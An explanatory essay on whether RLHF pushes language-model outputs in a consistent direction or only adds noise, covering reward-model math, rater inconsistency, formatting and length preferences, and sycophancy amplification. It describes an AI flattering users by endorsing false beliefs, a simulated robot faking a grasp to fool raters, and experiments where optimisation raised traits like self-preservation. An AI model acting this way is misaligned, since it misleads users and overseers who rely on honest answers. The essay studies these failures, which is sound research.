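# Does Training on Human Feedback Distort Model Outputs in a Direction or Only Add Noise?

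## What would count as directional distortion, and what as noise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. RLHF is now one of several training stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

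Raters get tired, overlook errors, and have tastes that have little to do with whether an answer is good. If the resulting mistakes push a model's answers in a consistent direction, for instance towards longer replies or agreement with the user, the distortion is directional. If they only make the answers less reliable, without a consistent direction, they are noise. An ordinary accuracy score can be the same in both cases.

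### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a program draws one of them, a word or piece of a word at a time. The same question can therefore get different answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7, about seventy of a hundred draws will be "yes." Saying that training "changed the model" means that it changed these probabilities.

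The process starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then produced rambling text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

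Post-training is all training after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training on human comparisons comes next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that set the pattern, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors. The SFT stage used example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the contractors then ranked model outputs for another 33,000. The last set of 31,000 prompts had no human labels, because a second model, the reward model, rated the outputs instead of the contractors.

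A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a pair of scores r(A) and r(B) into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Fitting means choosing scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

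This formula models each choice as a noisy reading of the answer's underlying strength. That describes a rater who clicks on the wrong answer by accident well enough, but not a hundred raters who all lean towards the more confident-sounding answer. Their shared taste becomes part of the score, and nothing in the fitting procedure separates it from quality.

In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, while a penalty holds it near its starting point, usually the SFT model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

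KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The training objective is then to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where β is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the more a high score counts against staying close. Many papers put β in front of the penalty, which makes it the inverse of the β used here. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having a penalty at all. It keeps the model among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the spread from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

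KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, but not in which direction. A model that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7 has a divergence of 0.082 from its starting point, and so does a model that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3.

Rafailov and colleagues also found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces the reward model's score with one computed from the language model's own probabilities. An answer's implied reward depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model does. DPO therefore fits the language model to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It uses the same comparisons and, in its usual form, the Bradley-Terry formula, so the language model can learn a taste that raters share just as easily.

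Current pipelines add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to math problems. A trait in a released model may come from any of these stages or from the base model. To attribute it to human feedback, one has to compare the model just before and just after the feedback stage.

### Bias and variance

The statistical division of error into bias and variance fits this problem. Bias is the gap between an estimate's average and the right value, and variance is the estimate's scatter around its own average. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

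Suppose a developer uses one training recipe many times, and every resulting model gives a fair coin a 0.7 probability of landing heads. A second recipe produces models that estimate 0.3 on half of its runs and 0.7 on the other half. The correct probability is 0.5, so every estimate is off by 0.2 and both recipes have a mean squared error of 0.04. The first recipe's estimates are always 0.7, so its error is entirely bias, of 0.2. The second recipe's estimates average 0.5, so it has no bias and its error is entirely variance. If the developer had trained only one model with each recipe and both had estimated 0.7, the recipes would have looked the same.

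Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this division to finished models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They report the share of error that comes from variance, which would be 0 for the steady recipe and 1 for the wavering one. On multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions, that share rose as the models reasoned for longer. This result is not evidence that the errors introduced by human feedback are mostly noise.

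One reason is that textbook variance comes from retraining a model many times, whereas Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and repeated the question, usually at least 30 times. The repetitions used new random draws and, in some tests, new worked examples in the prompt. A quirk that one training run picked up by chance shows up in every repetition, so their method counts it as bias.

The other reason is that the bias has two sources. Hägele and colleagues distinguish how far the model's average behaviour lies from its training objective and how far that objective lies from what the developers meant. Errors that raters share belong to the second. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no meaningful gap of that sort, so their result leaves the effect of human feedback open. They also worry that, where such a gap exists, it would come to dominate as models grow more capable.

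A directional distortion has the same sign across samples, prompts and training runs, so bias on single questions is not enough. A model that always gives 0.7 on one fair-coin question and always gives 0.3 on the next has a large bias on each and no variance on either, but its errors have no common direction. Squared errors don't show this, because squaring removes the sign. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) starts from the idea that one overall error can come from a poor choice of model or prompt, from biases that many models share, or from items that are hard. It divides the squared errors of language models into shares due to the model, the prompt, the item and their interactions, and it also supplies variants of the analysis that preserve the sign.

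### Distortion compared with what?

Bias can only be defined relative to a target. Hägele and colleagues could measure how much answers to open-ended safety questions varied, but they could not define the bias of those answers because the questions had no answer key. For training on human feedback, bias could be measured against at least four targets: the model before the training, the way human writers answer, the truth, and the behaviour the developers intended.

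The choice can reverse the conclusion. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. As an invented example, suppose a base model asserts the misconception in 40% of its answers before training and 45% after. Suppose also that a tenth of the prompts ask for a story whose narrator believes the misconception, and that the developers want the model to assert it only in those stories.

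| Reference | Share of answers asserting the misconception | Trained model (45%) against it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 5 points too high |
| Human writers | 50% | 5 points too low |
| The truth | 0% | 45 points too high |
| Intended behaviour | 10% | 35 points too high |

None of these references is right for every purpose. The model before training is the easiest to measure, and comparing against it isolates what a stage of training did, but that model has faults, and training does no harm by moving outputs away from them. Human writers are the natural standard for how varied answers should be. The truth can serve as a reference only where a question has a true answer, which excludes most advice and nearly all fiction.

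A directional shift counts as distortion only if it is unintended, because successful training also shifts outputs in a direction. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should add nothing to the source, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. The training was meant to produce these large, consistent shifts. During the same training, Ouyang and colleagues also saw scores fall on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. These declines count as distortion because they were unintended, and the researchers reduced them by changing the training procedure.

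It is not always clear what developers intended. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values at large. Whether longer answers count as a distortion depends on the aim. Lambert notes that many users like them, and also that they can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Longer answers are a success if the aim was to please raters, but if it was to inform readers, part of the extra length is probably a distortion, and measuring length alone can't show how much.

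### Where noise enters

Chance gets into the process at four levels:

- Labels. The same rater might choose differently tomorrow, and another rater might disagree today. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include a random term for this in their model of feedback, though they add that annotators' mistakes can be correlated.
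- Reward-model fit. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and another set of the same size would give somewhat different scores.
- Training run. Two runs on identical data can end in different models, because the random seed differs. Lambert advises developers to train with several seeds and notes that they can benefit from a lucky outlier.
- Sampling. One fixed model gives different answers to one prompt. Lambert reproduces figures from the open model Olmo 3, where repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A one-point drop from a single evaluation means little on GPQA and rather more on MMLU.

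Sampling adds a consistent directional shift as well as noise, because common settings cut off the least probable words at every step. Tan and colleagues show that the choice of setting changes how probable and how highly rated the resulting text is. Two models run under different settings may therefore seem to differ in a direction that training did not cause.

Noise in the labels can also look like directional distortion in the trained model. Suppose raters have no preference between bulleted answers and plain ones. Bullets should then win about 200 of 400 comparisons, give or take 10, and in one dataset they win 212. A reward model that fits this dataset faithfully scores bullets 0.12 points higher, and optimisation then favours bullets on every prompt. Someone who studies the finished model will find a consistent lean toward bullets, however many answers they draw. Fresh labels might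 have produced a lean toward plain text, so only repeating the process from the labelling stage can show that the lean was due to chance.

Even random errors can have a systematic effect. If careful raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time, and one label in five is flipped by accident, the labels will favor A only 74% of the time. The score gap inferred from the Bradley-Terry formula then shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.05. A still scores higher, but the errors have weakened the preference, as they would any other, and collecting more labels of the same quality will not restore it.

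### What averaging can remove

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging directly by drawing 320 answers from o4-mini for every GPQA question and averaging the model's stated probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. The same happens in the coin example. Averaging ten independent models from the wavering recipe cuts the expected squared error from 0.04 to 0.004, while averaging ten from the steady recipe still gives 0.7. Averaging over different developers' models does not help either if they all share the lean.

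More data has the same limit. Suppose raters pick the more confident of two equally good answers 55% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the preference could still be mistaken for chance, and a reward model might not learn it. With 40,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.25 points, and the reward model will learn the preference almost exactly.

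## Are the errors in human feedback random or systematic?

More labels cannot correct the mistakes that raters share, so it matters how common those mistakes are in real feedback. In point 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict raters' approval accurately learns these errors too, because it must also predict what they will approve by mistake. Yudkowsky further claims that perfectly maximising raters' approval would be fatal, but that claim concerns how hard a system optimises, which is a separate question from whether the errors are systematic.

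*Learning from Human Preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes a small example. Raters were teaching a simulated robot to grasp an object, and it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked to the raters like grasping. Anyone watching through that camera would probably have made the same mistake, so asking more people would not have helped.

The usual reply is that neural networks tolerate many wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and the networks still did well. This works as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one, which is easy to achieve with ten digits. If pictures of a 7 have one correct label and twenty random ones, each digit gets about two of the random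 labels, so 7 gets about three labels in total and every other digit gets about two.

A comparison between two answers has only one wrong label, so the right one needs more than half the votes. A preference shared by enough raters can take away that majority, which random mistakes cannot do. This kind of error is also harder to notice. Researchers can test a digit classifier against the true digits, but they usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same pool of raters, so a model that has learned the raters' shared preference will score better.

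### Flipped labels and shared tastes

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and chance flips a share e of the labels. A label then favours A if it did so originally and survived, or if it favoured B and flipped:

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 20% of the labels flip (e = 0.2), a preference of 0.8 for A becomes 0.68. A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. In this example, the developer needs nearly four times as many comparisons to establish the winner with the same confidence.

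Random flips also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. Suppose raters choose an answer without a dangerous mistake 99% of the time and a tidily formatted answer 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rates to score gaps of 4.6 and 0.41 points. If one label in five is flipped at random, the gaps fall to 1.35 and 0.24. Both preferences keep their direction, but avoiding the mistake now counts for less than six times as much as tidiness, down from eleven times.

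Now suppose that an answer is 0.3 points worse than another but agrees with the user. Careful raters would choose it 43% of the time. If raters unwittingly add 0.5 points for agreement, the worse answer leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of comparisons. As with the taste for confident answers, collecting more labels only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random only lowers the 55% to 53%.

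The bonus decides only close comparisons, because an answer that is worse by more than 0.5 points still loses most of the time. Shared tastes should therefore cause most of their errors where raters can hardly tell which of two answers is better.

### Raters who contradict themselves

One way to look for random error is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, bring this idea over from survey research and use it to ask whether raters' answers are preferences at all. They describe three ways in which an answer can fail to be one:

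- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question, months apart, hardly correlated.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out. People choose differently when they read "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although the facts are the same.
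- A measurement artifact comes from the rating task, for instance when a rater misreads the scale or when raters take "helpful" to mean different things.

Their tests check whether a rater scores the same item similarly at different times, under different wordings and in a different order, and whether the rater's scores on related items are consistent with each other.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data from PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They looked at pairs of near-identical items that one person had scored. In 136 pairs, about 20% of the total, the scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average gap in those pairs was 34 points. In 44 cases the prompt and answer were exactly the same. One rater scored the same routine greeting in reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged whether the content gave anyone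 grounds for a preference, and classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a real but unsettled preference. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in feedback generally.

Non-attitudes are noise. Constructed preferences are a directional error if a given wording pushes people the same way, and noise if it doesn't. The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains an example of each. Its 100 raters scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, and the researchers identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in substance. Within these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

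In one pair, both prompts asked how to find security weaknesses in an app, and 22.2% of raters gave them scores that far apart. In another, both prompts asked for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and 24.2% of raters did so. The security prompts had mean harm scores of 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences mostly cancelled out. The reactor prompts had means of 79.6 and 64.7, so any model fitted to those scores would learn a difference of about 15 points. That difference may not come from wording alone, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find one of the reactor requests more alarming.

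Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters lean in one direction, toward lower harm scores. For each rater, they divided the variance of the harm scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme no more uniformly than randomly chosen prompts. Raters below the median ratio, the more consistent half, gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than raters above it, and the ratio's correlation with the mean harm score was −0.65. Dropping the inconsistent raters would therefore raise the average harm score as well as make the labels more consistent.

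The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, though, because it compares scores for different prompts. Someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe prompts on one theme will have a higher ratio than someone who scores everything on that theme near 100. That difference alone could produce part of the correlation.

It is also unclear how many labels the filter changes. The main text reports that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix simulates panels of five raters and gives 17 flipped prompts for panels of consistent raters and 11 for panels of inconsistent ones. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 would be 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from. None of these figures shows that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether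 such filtering improves a reward model.

### Why consistent raters can still be wrong

Removing inconsistent raters can even strengthen the effect of a shared taste on the data. Suppose that two answers are always equally good, that 20 of 100 raters always pick the longer one, and that the other 80 pick at random. Longer answers win 60% of comparisons. If every rater judges each pair twice, the 20 will make the same choice every time, but the 80 will do so only about half the time. If the 80 are then removed for inconsistency, longer answers will win every comparison.

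Repeating a question can reveal only errors that change between the repetitions. Swapping the order of two answers exposes a habit of picking whichever comes first, because the rater then picks a different answer, but a rater who always prefers the longer answer will pick the same one in either order. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repetition also misses raters who always read "helpful" as "informative". They recommend interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same items, but comparing groups won't reveal a habit they all share. Finding a shared preference requires changing the preferred trait, such as length, while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

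### Length, lists and bold text

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers that contained bold text, lists, emojis or certain other features, then removed the feature to make 200 matched pairs for each. Seven preference models chose between the two versions. A model indifferent to formatting should pick the formatted version about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

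| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

Six of the seven judges strongly favour bold text. The judges disagree about emojis, which Skywork-Critic nearly always prefers and FsfairX nearly always rejects. Training against either one would consistently push a model towards or away from emojis, depending on which reward model the developer picked. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a win rate above 50% isn't necessarily an error. But a win rate of 98% or 99% would be justified only if bold text helped in nearly every answer.

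The evidence about people is weaker, because it comes from answers that differed in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues examined about 50,000 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's choices on another set of prompts mostly showed stronger preferences of the same kind. The answers it chose averaged 325 words and those it rejected 239, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Some of the longer answers presumably won because they contained more of what the visitor had asked for, so the 32-word gap among human voters neither measures a bias towards length nor sets an upper limit on it. Raters may also favour wording that seems familiar, which would affect how varied a model's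 answers are.

The researchers then measured how few biased labels it takes to create a preference in a reward model. They removed every example containing a list from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added comparisons in which the version with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of comparisons favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

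This result is the best answer to the argument from noisy digits. Those networks learned despite twenty noisy labels for every correct one because the right digit was still the most common label. Here, slanted labels making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a bias toward lists, because they all favoured lists and the rest of the data contained no lists to contradict them. In ordinary data, annotators sometimes reject responses with lists, so creating the bias would probably take more than 0.7%.

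Zhang and colleagues could also remove most of the preference without retraining raters. They gave a reward model two outputs, one to capture whatever correlated with the amount of bold text and the other to serve as the score. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%. They also tested the model on a public benchmark for reward models, after removing pairs with unequal formatting. Accuracy changed by 1.1 points or less in three categories and rose by 3.5 in the fourth, so the model's ability to score other qualities did not depend on its preference for bold text.

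### Recovering raters' tastes from their choices

Matched pairs find only the tastes that someone has thought to test. An early attempt to cast a wider net was Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, who studied HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 160,800 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each text showed any of 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were possible side effects, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They then fitted a regression to a reward model's scores:

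reward = prompt effect + Σ β(k) × [1 if the text has feature k, otherwise 0] + error

The coefficient β(k) is the number of points that feature k adds when the other features stay the same. Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained only on other datasets and one also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as Anthropic would have wanted. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so in this case the human labels weakened a preference for polish that the reward model already had, although one might have expected them to add one.

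The later version of the reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. Many of these were probably close calls, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo's assessment matched the label only 34% of the time. This could mean that the human labels were wrong or that the language models shared preferences, and the regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

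Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, learned the features from the data instead of using a fixed list. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that stayed accurate on new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers.

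These few features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Much of what raters prefer can therefore be described compactly, as Yudkowsky said of their errors, though most preferences are not errors. The full reward model scored 0.766 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random mistakes must account for some of the shortfall from a perfect score, along with personal tastes and anything the reward model failed to learn.

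Two preferences were consistent across the datasets, for direct answers that stay on topic and for structured formatting. Many others reversed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, but PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other trait that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, while giving definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points in PRISM. Apart from formatting and directness, then, the direction of human raters' preferences depends on the raters and the task.

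The largest effect on LMArena was a dislike of refusals, which put an answer that refused at a 31-point disadvantage. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests and that voters had chosen the answer that complied. A reward model trained on these votes picked the right answer in only 8.9% of the safety cases on a public test. Random labels would have left it near the 25% expected from guessing, so a score this low is strong evidence that the labels systematically favoured the wrong answer. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere on the test. The voters may have wanted the answers they chose, and their labels are errors only when judged against the behaviour that the developer of a public assistant would intend.

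A systematic error can arise even when no rater has made a mistake. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points of win rate, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggested that sustainability had little to do with those prompts, and that raters sensibly preferred answers that kept to the question. A reward model trained on these choices may still learn to score sustainability lower in general, even on prompts about it.

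## How does optimisation turn a preference into a shift in the outputs?

A reward model's preferences affect the text users see once a developer trains a language model to score well on it. The resulting shift in outputs can be much larger or smaller than the preference behind it, because it also depends on what the language model wrote before this training. For an idealised version of the training, a short formula gives the size and direction of the shift.

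### Multiplying the starting probabilities

The developer wants to maximise the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the developer could set the probability of every possible answer to a prompt directly. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, and r(y) the answer's reward. The best choice is then

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward), then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

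To prove this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/β) × [log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z]. Putting that into the objective for an arbitrary distribution q leaves

(1/β) × [log Z − KL(q‖π*)]

Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals π* and positive otherwise, so no q does better than π*. DPO gets its implied rewards by rearranging the formula for π*.

Odds are easier to work with here because Z cancels when comparing two kinds of answer. Suppose a starting model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and endorsing answers all score 0.5 points more than correcting ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would pick the endorsing answer over the correcting one in 62% of comparisons. The starting odds of endorsement are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.5) = 1.65, and the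 model endorses the belief 41% of the time. At β = 4, with the same rater preference, the factor is exp(2) = 7.4 and the rate is 76%.

### What sets the direction

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to derive the change in any behaviour that one can express as a number. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

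average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers. It is positive if endorsing answers tend to carry larger weights exp(βr) than the rest. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of answers with the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the example above this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.19 = 0.114, the same rise of 11 points.

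When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in p is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. At β = 1, this approximation gives 10.5 points, while the exact figure is 11.4. So under weak optimisation, the sign of the reward gap determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes will hardly become more sycophantic. This is true under weak optimisation pressure but not under strong pressure. If the model initially endorses the user's belief 1% of the time, the same half-point gap raises that to 1.6% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 10.

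The reward gap comes from comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the gap equals the average log-odds that an endorsing answer wins. This average can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other tenth lose 99% of the time. Endorsing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average reward is 0.09 points lower than that of corrections.

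That negative gap predicts the direction of the shift only when β is below about 0.1. At β = 1, the bad answers have almost disappeared, the decent endorsing answers have become more common, and the endorsement rate has risen from 30% to 37%. As β grows, the outcome depends more on the best-scoring answers in each group and less on the averages.

The shift can reverse as optimisation pressure (β) increases. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 3. Endorsement rises from 30% to 49% at β = 1, then falls to 39% at β = 2 and 9.5% at β = 3, because the rare corrections that score 3 eventually outweigh all other answers. A developer who measures the direction of the shift at one value of β therefore can't assume it will be the same at another.

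### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by drawing N answers from the starting model and keeping the one that scores highest. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive a similar expression:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U(y) is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. In the running example, the highest-scoring answer endorses the false belief unless all N answers are corrections, so the endorsement rate is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for four answers and 99.7% for sixteen. Only the ranking matters, so a gap of 0.01 points would have the same effect as a gap of 0.5, provided every endorsing answer still outscored every correction.

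Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to test their theory. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, in which a user either suggests an answer but admits being unsure, or challenges the model's reply by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. They scored all 128 with three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

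Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user made a suggestion. The larger reward models did no better. On most prompts, however, corrections scored higher, so optimisation should make a model less sycophantic there.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different model that had been through SFT only. As N increased, endorsement became more common on prompts with a positive reward gap and rarer on prompts with a negative one. This result follows partly from the method, since best-of-N selects the highest-ranked answer. But the researchers had measured the gaps on answers written under instruction, and the test shows that the sign of the gap carried over to answers another model wrote without those instructions.

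Their evidence on training itself is weaker. They compared the SFT model with a public version that had also been trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and found more sycophancy in the PPO version. Because they didn't train the PPO version themselves, the comparison doesn't link the increase to the reward gaps they had measured.

The gaps may also reflect style. A model told to support the user probably sounds warmer and more certain than one told to check the facts, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Optimisation would favour answers that agree with the user whether the reward came from the agreement or the style, but a developer would need to know which it was to fix the problem. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour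 and suggests blue.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, where

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the running example λ is 0.5, and the rate stays at 30%. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the researchers have not tested it in training. It also holds the model to its starting rate, which is an improvement on 76% but still wrong if the reference is the truth.

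### Traits that travel with quality

A trait can have a positive reward gap even if nobody likes it, as long as answers with the trait are better in some other respect. To demonstrate this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, so that for prompts containing "can you" it produced either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept the best and worst answers to each prompt as a training pair.

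When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 picked the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.2% of the training pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human raters who followed the same procedure produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%.

A reward model fitted to these pairs gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. Training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Best-of-N sampling raised it from 20% with one answer to 60% with sixteen. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine other traits, including sexist claims, praise for Tesla and a wish for self-preservation, and all nine became more common.

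They then replaced their reward model with four public ones, each of which scored matched answers higher without "AI". The word still became more common as N grew, because the answers that contained it were better. A matched-pair test like the one that revealed the preference for bold text would find no preference for "AI" in any of the four models. But optimisation responds to the reward gap among the answers the starting model writes, and that gap also reflects whatever else tends to occur with the trait.

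The effect depended on how the word "AI" was linked to quality. When answers containing it were only slightly better, the word's rate rose from 11% to 33% as the number of answers increased from one to sixteen. When answers with and without it were about equally good, the rate didn't rise. A slanted dataset could also affect models that had no such link of their own. After PPO with a reward model trained on the slanted pairs, the word's rate rose from 10% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B.

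Hahm and colleagues engineered the correlation and leave open whether anything like it arises in ordinary training. I think mild versions are probably hard to avoid in principle, since a model's better answers will usually differ from its worse ones in other ways besides quality. But the near-total takeover came from an extreme case.

### When noise acquires a direction

Random errors in the rewards don't cancel out, even if they raise some answers and lower others by the same amount, because the weights are exponential. At β = 2, an answer the reward model overrates by one point gets 7.4 times its proper weight, and an answer it underrates by one point gets 0.14 times its proper weight. These multipliers average 3.8, but would average 1 if the errors cancelled out.

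If the rewards within a group of answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average weight is exp(βμ + β²σ²/2). The odds of group 1 against group 0 therefore change by a factor of

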